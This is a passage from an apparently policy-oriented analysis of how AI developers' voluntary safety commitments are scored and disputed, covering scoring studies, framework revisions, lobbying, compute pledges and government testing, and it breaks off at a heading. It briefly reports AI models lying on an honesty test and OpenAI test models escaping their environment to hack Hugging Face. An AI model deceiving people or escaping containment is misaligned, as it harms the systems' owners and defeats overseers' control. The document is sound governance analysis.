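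Larkfield would lose a benefit but suffer no penalty. A company that had never promised outside testing would also wait three years, so its silence would give it no advantage over Larkfield. This avoids unfairly punishing only the companies that made promises. A vague promise would earn no credit because nobody could verify that the company had kept it.

The strict default would take more work at first, but Belfield expects governance of frontier AI to concern only five to ten of the largest companies, whereas the IAEA has to cover more than 180 states. If each company trained models above the threshold, that would mean 20 to 40 evaluations in the first year.

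## How developers' records are measured and what they show

Before a regulator gives Larkfield's rival a year's credit for keeping its voluntary commitments, it has to establish that the rival kept them. Three groups of researchers have scored real developers on related questions. One looked for evidence that companies had carried out their promises to the White House, a second had experts grade developers' overall safety practices, and a third assessed what developers' safety frameworks commit them to. A watchdog group has also collected cases in which a developer seems to have broken its own rules.

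### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, limits access to staff who need it, and has a programme to detect insider threats.

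The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree on about 50%, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

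The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results, because Palantir scores 0% in the first calculation and 100% in the second. With only sixteen companies, that one score changes the average by six points. It also changes Palantir's total from 37% to 47%.

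The companies scored highest on watermarking, with an average of 92%. But the commitment concerns audio and images, and many companies received the points because they make no models that produce either. Each of these companies got four points this way, as many as Apple earned in total. Apple does make such models and scored zero on watermarking.

The companies' ranking also depends on how much weight each commitment gets. Google scores higher than Microsoft if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft leads by 74% to 72% if every commitment counts equally, regardless of how many indicators each contains.

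Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even if their other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta got a point on protecting children for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers question whether promises as broad as "protecting children" mean much.

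The same vagueness affected an earlier, less formal review, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first pledges. In it, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that most companies technically met most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly. For example, the companies had promised bug bounties, or rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's bounties complied with the text of the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

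Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, contrary to its promise. Five months later, OpenAI met both of Wang and colleagues' indicators on bounties. OpenAI may have changed the programme between the two assessments, or the assessors may have interpreted the promise differently. A regulator would have to find out which before counting either result for or against the company.

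A yes-or-no indicator cannot record a partial answer such as Meta's reply to another of his criticisms. The commitments mention tests of whether a model can copy itself, which Meta did not appear to run. A spokesperson told Transformer that Meta did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-replication.

### A report card for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than companies' promises. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

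The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used press reports as well as company documents, and they surveyed the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The reviewers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

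Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral failed. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is a C in the index's table but a C+ in its text, so it is unclear whether a rule for companies graded below C+ would apply to OpenAI. The scores of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud differ by only 0.01. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed about a company.

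A low grade in the index is not evidence that a company broke a commitment. Some indicators concern voluntary commitments, such as whether a company signed the Seoul text and published a framework. Others cover things that companies mostly never promised: benchmark results, military contracts, support for a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and a response to the institute's own survey.

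The index's most relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approach dangerous limits. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks generally.

### The text of safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks in which twelve AI companies set out their voluntary safety commitments. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

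The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. One criterion asks whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well, and 100% if its commitment could hardly be better. A company that says it "may consider" a measure gets less credit than one that commits to taking the measure.

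Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that other industries took decades to reach. A company that adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. That figure is useful to a legislature looking for a realistic minimum because at least one company has already put each of those provisions in writing, although this doesn't show that the provisions work.

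SaferAI had helped write the framework of one company it scored, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether they scored G42 generously.

#### Unexplained changes

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found that both revisions weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

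xAI's draft of February 2025 committed it to have outsiders test its safeguards. The version of August 2025 says only that xAI "may" give outside testers certain documents. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, which became "may notify".

Google DeepMind's changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 were more technical:

- One threshold concerns models that speed up AI research. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the pace of 2020–2024 as an example of what would count. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates".
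- Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review safety decisions. Version 3.0 mentions an "appropriate governance function".
- Version 3.0 allows the company to take account of how much risk its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

The researchers draw limited conclusions from this evidence, because a company may learn that its first threshold was badly designed, or it may simplify a public document while its internal rules get stricter. Outsiders can't tell which has happened without a list of the changes and the reasons for them.

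The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly. A small change that a company never explained could be a breach, while Anthropic's much larger retreat from its pause pledge probably was not, because the company published a long explanation. A record that counted only how far each framework had weakened would wrongly treat Anthropic's change as the more serious breach.

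### How well the measures agree

The table shows the three sets of results for the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index.

| Developer | White House promises with public evidence (Wang and colleagues) | General safety grade (Future of Life Institute) | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | C or C+ (2.28) | 33% |
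| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | C (2.01) | 20% |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) | 21% |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | No framework |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | No framework |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | No framework |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places on every measure, though not always in the same order. Google DeepMind and Meta come next. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework but much lower on its general grade. Stelling and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to Meta's more explicit commitments on paper. Other assessments gave more weight to factors such as published safety research. Only four of the nine companies have all three scores, and the companies that worry the reviewers most have the least documented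 records.

The agreement between the measures is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share some inputs. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

The two sets of scores differ far more in level than in how they rank companies. OpenAI scores 83% on the White House commitments and 33% on its safety framework, because Wang and colleagues required only minimal evidence, while SaferAI compared frameworks with the practice of nuclear plants. If a government decided to inspect companies scoring below 50% more closely, the framework scores would lead it to inspect all twelve companies. The White House scores would lead it to inspect seven of the sixteen, including Adobe and Apple but none of the six Forum members, who build most of the advanced models. The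 scores can't support such a rule, but they can help a regulator decide which questions to ask a company.

### Disputed cases

Individual cases may be more useful than averages because a regulator can examine what a company promised and what it did. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases documented by the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. The Midas Project includes the companies' replies alongside its own accusations, but it chose and summarised both, so a regulator would want to see the original documents. The other assessments provide a partial check on its account.

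#### OpenAI and the meaning of a rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then required safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard.

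OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

The Future of Life Institute's summary of the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements at the High level. The summary supports Gallagher's reading but doesn't settle whether the safeguards apply to a model that is High in cybersecurity alone. OpenAI's answer is weak even on its own terms, because if the company can't reliably test for long-range autonomy, it can't show that the model lacked it and therefore didn't need the safeguards.

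It would be reasonable to record this as a probable breach that OpenAI disputes. No independent body could decide what the rule meant before the model came out, so OpenAI applied its own interpretation.

#### Google and an updated model

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

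The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

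Her inference is plausible, but it may not matter much. A score that more than doubles looks like a material increase in performance whichever underlying model produced it, so the promise to evaluate probably applied. Google says it did evaluate, but it had not promised to publish the results, as Stelling and colleagues point out in their assessment of its framework. Google may therefore have kept its promise without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it. A record should list the promise as "unverified" and include a request for the date and content of the further evaluations.

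#### xAI's honesty limit

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually precise limit. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test.

xAI answered that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher responds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks on their own. The simpler objection is that a company should list its exceptions before it needs them. If the framework had no exception for coding models when xAI published it, this is the clearest breach of the named disputes.

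The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure in xAI's framework for deciding about deployment after a threshold is breached. They also found no person or body with defined authority to make that decision.

Gallagher's article also shows how easily a watchdog can get a record wrong. She writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate of 49%", just below the threshold. She presumably means a dishonesty rate, which would put the model within the limit. Taken literally, the phrase would mean the model was honest less than half the time and may have exceeded the limit. xAI could quickly correct such an error if it had the chance to comment on the entry.

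#### xAI's missed deadline

xAI was also late. It published a draft framework in February 2025, but Gallagher says that this consisted largely of placeholders and that the fuller version came six months after the company's own deadline under the Seoul commitments. She reports no explanation from xAI for the delay.

It is easy to prove that a document was late, but harder to decide whether xAI's draft counted as a framework. If it did, xAI met its deadline and then weakened several commitments, as Stelling and colleagues found. If it didn't, xAI missed its deadline, but the August version didn't weaken anything that had been in force. Those compiling the record shouldn't count both the missed deadline and the weakening against xAI unless they explain how the same document can be a draft for one purpose and a commitment for the other.

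xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, between the draft and final versions of its safety framework. The model came out without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though xAI had committed to share its evaluations. Stelling and colleagues also report that the model's cyber abilities exceeded thresholds in the draft that were missing from the final version. Because the final version came a month after the release, people will suspect that xAI removed the thresholds to suit the model. The dates don't prove that, so a regulator would have to ask xAI why it made the change.

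#### Pause pledges that depend on competitors

The Future of Life Institute says four companies weakened their pledges. Under each of these pledges, what a company must do can now depend on what its rivals do. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They thought Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also retreated. Meta's threshold, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a model no more dangerous than a rival's would not reach it.

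Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally is the fullest answer from any of the four developers. The Frontier Model Forum, to which all four belong, has also warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's old pledge was also less absolute than much of the criticism suggests. Under the May 2025 version of its policy, the company could already lower its required safeguards if a competitor was creating the same danger without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to acknowledge how much risk AI posed overall and press the US government to regulate. A fair record would compare that clause with its replacement instead of treating the change as a move from an unconditional promise to none.

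These changes are best recorded as weakened commitments rather than broken ones, as long as each company announced its new terms before relying on them. They still matter to a regulator because, if each of four companies may relax its commitments when the others do, one company's decision can lower the standard for all four without any of them breaking its framework.

### What the scores cannot show

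#### Silence and breach

Wang and colleagues give a company zero on an indicator when they find no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken the promise, or it may have kept it and said nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly.

Suppose Larkfield and its rival each keep 24 of the 30 promises. Larkfield publishes evidence for half of those 24 and scores 40%, while its rival publishes evidence for 22 and scores 73%. They have behaved equally well, but their scores differ by about as much as the real scores of Frontier Model Forum members and the other signatories. The scores alone therefore can't rule out that the real gap comes from disclosure, particularly since large companies tend to publish more, though this example doesn't prove that it does.

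The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where companies did badly and have an obvious reason for secrecy. The Future of Life Institute did not grade how much companies invest in this because they so rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues reply that for every indicator on the subject, at least one company had published enough to earn the point, so some openness must be compatible with security. Both are right, which suggests that a regulator should ask to see the evidence in confidence. If Larkfield then refuses, its refusal is better evidence about the company than the original zero was.

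#### Words and conduct

A framework's score measures what the company has written. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for its promise of annual external audits, but did not check whether any audit took place. They suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company with a short framework may have strict internal rules that its score does not reflect.

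A framework can also score well on a criterion without protecting anyone. For example, a company gets credit for clearly defining a threshold even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

It can also be unclear which text to score. Anthropic has a second framework, written for legal compliance, which Stelling and colleagues left out because the Responsible Scaling Policy was more comprehensive. That choice is sensible if the aim is to credit a company's best promises, but the compliance framework may matter more for finding out what the law could hold the company to.

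Scores based on published documents also miss bad conduct. Transformer reports that an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues could not count this because they excluded press reports, and OpenAI received full marks for testing its models by attacking them. Their rule is fair to companies, which might otherwise lose points over a false allegation, but it makes a company's score depend entirely on what it chooses to publish.

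#### Companies that promise nothing

Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish a safety framework, but had not published one by June 2026. DeepSeek never signed and has no framework either. A count of broken Seoul promises would show one for Mistral and none for DeepSeek, although the public knows equally little about what either company would do if its model turned out to be dangerous.

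The proportion of promises kept is not a useful measure, because DeepSeek has no promises to count. It has signed a Chinese set of safety commitments, but the Future of Life Institute quotes one that asks companies to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". It would be hard to show that a company had failed to do that.

The institute avoids the problem by grading practices instead of promises. It gives both Mistral and DeepSeek an F for safety frameworks, and their overall scores are close, at 0.33 and 0.47 respectively. This approach is better for identifying which developers need watching. But the grades don't measure whether companies kept their commitments, and a regulator that relied on them would be judging companies by standards they had not accepted.

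Mistral's case also shows that the clearest breaches are failures to publish a promised framework, which can be established without interpreting ambiguous clauses. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised a framework and had not published one, including Inflection, Z.ai (under its former name, Zhipu AI) and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Most of the argument, however, concerns companies that did publish one, because a detailed framework gives critics something to check.

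### What a fair record would need

#### Promises that someone can check

Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. A commitment should also suit the company that makes it, since a promise to protect model weights has little relevance for a company that builds few models. A later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

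Larkfield's promise that outside experts would test each major model before release is not specific enough to check without first deciding which models are major, who counts as an outside expert and when a test is complete. The company could instead promise to give two laboratories in which it has no financial interest at least four weeks' access to every model trained with more than 10^25 operations. It could also promise to publish the laboratories' names and the dates of access by the day of release. Anyone could then check whether it had published these details on time, and an auditor could check the rest.

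Each entry in a developer's record should identify the version of the framework in force when the company acted, and keep the text of that version after the company replaces it. Otherwise a grader may judge a model released in July by rules that the company wrote in August. Companies should list their changes to the framework and the reasons for them, as Anthropic did with its new policy. Wang and colleagues also want companies to report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its commitments with its actions.

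#### A right of reply

A company should see an entry about its record before publication and be able to answer it, because the answer may clarify or correct the entry. In the cases above, Google's second answer changed the question from whether it had run new tests to whether anyone could verify them, and xAI could have corrected the figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking.

Companies' replies to graders need to be checked. Meta said it had met its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing documents about its models. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they read the promise as requiring more than public disclosure. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards its commitments but did not specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. In both cases, the record should include the company's answer, the grader's response and the wording they disagree about.

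Assessments of whether a company kept a commitment need more than two categories. Six would cover the cases here: kept, weakened with reasons, weakened without reasons, broken, disputed and unverified. A separate note would show where a company had made no promise. A regulator could then respond differently to each, for example by asking for documents where an entry is unverified and reserving closer inspection for companies with several broken commitments.

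#### A neutral judge

None of the existing graders is well placed to make binding decisions. The Midas Project campaigns against the conduct it records, SaferAI has advised one of the companies it scored, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies partly on whether they answer its survey. Their work may still be right, and SaferAI's published reasoning is easy to check. But a company facing extra inspections because of such a record could reasonably object to who had judged it.

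Companies are no better placed to judge themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic gave in to the pressure, but outsiders cannot confirm that from a published framework.

Gallagher proposes financial accounting as a model. In the United States, an independent board with technical expertise, rather than the audited companies, writes the accounting rules, and a federal agency oversees the board. For AI, she cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would decide what safety rules should achieve, and licensed private bodies would work out how to achieve it. She also warns that audits achieve little when the standard requires almost nothing, because a company that has promised almost nothing will pass.

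A judge of commitment records would need less power than that, at least at first. It would have to see unpublished test results and security logs, keep them confidential, and decide what disputed clauses meant. It would also have to work quickly in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had been able to ask for a ruling on its framework before the release, it could have added the safeguards or corrected the wording, and might have avoided a breach.

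## Public commitments compared with private conduct and private agreements

Graders who rely on published documents can miss much of what a company does in private. A company might lobby against the rules it says it wants, or give its safety researchers less computing power than it promised. It might use contracts to stop former staff from criticising it, or give government testers access to a model later than the public expects. Journalists and campaigners have accused leading developers of all of these practices, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

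### Support for regulation and lobbying

The Future of Life Institute, whose 2026 index covers lobbying as well as safety practices, concluded that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

Its most detailed evidence is about OpenAI. In 2023 the company lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, arguing that models such as GPT-4 should not face strict duties unless someone adapted them for specific uses. In 2024 it opposed the California bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In 2025 it supported national rules that would override state rules, and it wrote to Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety".

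The record doesn't clearly support critics' suggestion that OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 53. The institute's evidence sheet lists "no public stance", but its summary of the reviewers' comments says that OpenAI opposed the bill. The letter to Newsom may explain the discrepancy, because people could read its general request to avoid extra state requirements as opposition to the bill or as no stance on it.

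On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make the same law stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, says OpenAI is the first major developer to request changes. In July, two models OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's disclosure rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI now wants the law to cover models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, so a model that escaped its test environment without accessing anyone else's systems might not count.

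The request could mean that OpenAI learned from the incident, or that it expected a stricter law and wanted to influence the wording. Its other positions don't show which explanation is right. It endorsed Illinois's S.B. 315, but the institute's reviewers said the company had backtracked on Illinois legislation within a month. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped start Leading the Future, a political group that has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against "burdensome regulation", including pre-release safety testing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund such groups. Without evidence to the contrary, a regulator should not treat Brockman's political activity as the company's.

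Trade associations create a similar difficulty. Google and Meta both belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed S.B. 315. Either company may have asked for that position or argued against it in private. David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta and later helped Californian legislators write AI bills, told a Senate committee that executives' calls for regulation deserve scepticism. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024) reports that Harris had learned how the industry works behind the scenes to weaken or block bills it dislikes.

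A company's lobbying can also match its public statements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and S.B. 315 and announced a $20 million donation to a group that supports AI guardrails.

A company can oppose a bill and still test its models carefully, so the institute goes too far when it thinks the mismatch makes companies' commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul text required anyone to support a particular law. Lobbying therefore doesn't belong in a commitment record unless a company promised to back a measure and then worked against it. Legislators should still consider lobbying when a company tells them that voluntary promises make a law unnecessary.

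### Computing power for alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team had never received anything close to 20%.

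Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI also said it was moving the team's members into its other research groups instead of keeping a separate team. Neither reply included a figure for computing power.

The promise is harder to check than it sounds because it can be read in two ways. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled its capacity every year. The promise could mean that the team could use 20 units each year, or that it would receive 20 units in total over four years, an average of five a year. In the fourth year, OpenAI would have 800 units, so the team's share would be 2.5% on the first reading and about 0.6% on the second. Many people who heard "20%" probably expected the team to get a fifth of OpenAI's computing power every year.

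The four years also run until July 2027, so the 2024 reports could show a poor start but not a final breach. OpenAI could in principle still make up the difference, although it has disbanded the team that was meant to use the computing power. A commitment record would most fairly list the pledge as "unverified" and note that several insiders described a large shortfall.

Testimony from another former employee is consistent with theirs but doesn't confirm the figure. Miller reports that William Saunders told the Senate committee he had resigned from OpenAI after the company cut back his team. Harris said the teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed.

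### Openness and staff contracts

The best evidence of a gap between public and private conduct comes from OpenAI's contracts with departing staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked them to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity he expected to lose made up most of his family's net worth.

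Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. The company released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and removed those terms from its exit paperwork.

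In this case the documents are public and the company accepted the main facts, so a grader has little to interpret. The contracts could have kept broken safety commitments from becoming known, though they did not break one themselves. Former employees were best able to say whether the alignment team had received its promised computing power.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and told the people who had signed them that they were free to disclose that fact and to raise safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

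### Government testing and the terms of access

In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access agreed at Bletchley Park. The public could not easily check what the developers had agreed to, because the summit's published statement on testing described collaboration between governments and companies but set no dates and did not specify what testers would receive.

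The companies' answers to Politico were mostly about practicality. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said developers could not satisfy separate requirements in every country. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of testing before release but said it was very difficult to do.

FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. A commitment record that ended that April would therefore have been unfair to Anthropic. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". That wording covers access two months before release as well as access the evening before, so a record that relied on the August announcement could not have shown how much testing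 time either company allowed.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaching its Seoul commitments over the model. Google told TIME that it was meeting those commitments and that its models underwent safety checks, including by the UK institute. TIME reported that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

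Google may have kept to the text of the Seoul commitments. Signatories promised to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all", governments were involved in assessing risk. Neither promise requires a company to give the UK institute a model before release. But someone who heard that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro would naturally assume it did so before public release.

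Companies could prevent this confusion by publishing the date each outside tester received a model. The dates would reveal no trade secrets and nothing useful to an attacker.

### When private practice is better than the public record

A company may also do more for safety than it can show. It may need to keep model weights private for security, and contracts or privacy law may prevent it from releasing customers' data. Test results should also stay private if they include instructions for making a weapon.

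Anthropic's dealings with METR show that a reviewer may see much that the public cannot. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. Anthropic's next risk report, from February 2026, considered the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this report relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine.

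The private evidence did not always help Anthropic. METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were not detailed enough. The reviewers had much deeper access for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. They agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

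On the same day, METR published a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for an earlier set of models, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

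Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

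That is a serious reason for secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which redactions serve which purpose. METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

Deep access did lead to a specific question about a commitment. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the study alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. A grader with only the company's earlier documents would have had much less reason to raise the question.

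### How a public record can penalize candour

If regulators use public information to decide how often to inspect developers, a company can benefit from publishing less bad news as well as from describing its good work more fully.

Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. The institute reasonably criticised this, because a dangerous model can do harm before its release. The other eight companies may have done the same or worse, but they avoided this criticism because they had not disclosed their practice.

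The Hugging Face attack raises the same problem. Constantin notes that California's disclosure rules did not require OpenAI to report its models' part in the attack, but the company revealed it anyway. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI and cited the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has good reason to act on a serious incident, however it learns of one, but using a voluntary disclosure in a lawsuit may discourage other developers from disclosing incidents.

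A regulator can make reporting an incident cheaper on average than concealing it by raising the penalty for concealment, increasing the chance of discovery, or reducing the cost of reporting. Suppose that Larkfield has a serious incident, and that reporting it would bring extra inspections costing the company 5. If concealment has a 20% chance of being discovered, the penalty has to be above 25, since 20% of 25 is 5. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a penalty above 10 would be enough. A penalty above 10 would also be enough with a 20% chance of discovery if the regulator went easier on self-reported incidents, so that reporting cost Larkfield only 2.

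A fair rule would therefore treat an incident more leniently if the company reported it promptly than if someone else uncovered it. The rule would also need a way to find incidents that companies don't report.

### What other sources of information would reveal

OpenAI's 20% promise is a useful test of the alternatives, because the facts existed inside the company and the public never saw them.

#### Confidential reporting

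A regulator could have required OpenAI to report every quarter how much computing power the alignment team had requested and how much it had received. The company would have had no commercial reason to refuse, since the figures would have stayed private. The same reporting requirement would work for the wording of exit agreements and the dates on which government testers received a model.

But the company prepares the report, so it might count ordinary product work as alignment research, and the regulator might not notice. Confidential reporting also reveals only what officials think to ask about, and in 2023 few would have asked whether former staff could lose their equity for criticising their employer.

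#### Whistleblower protection

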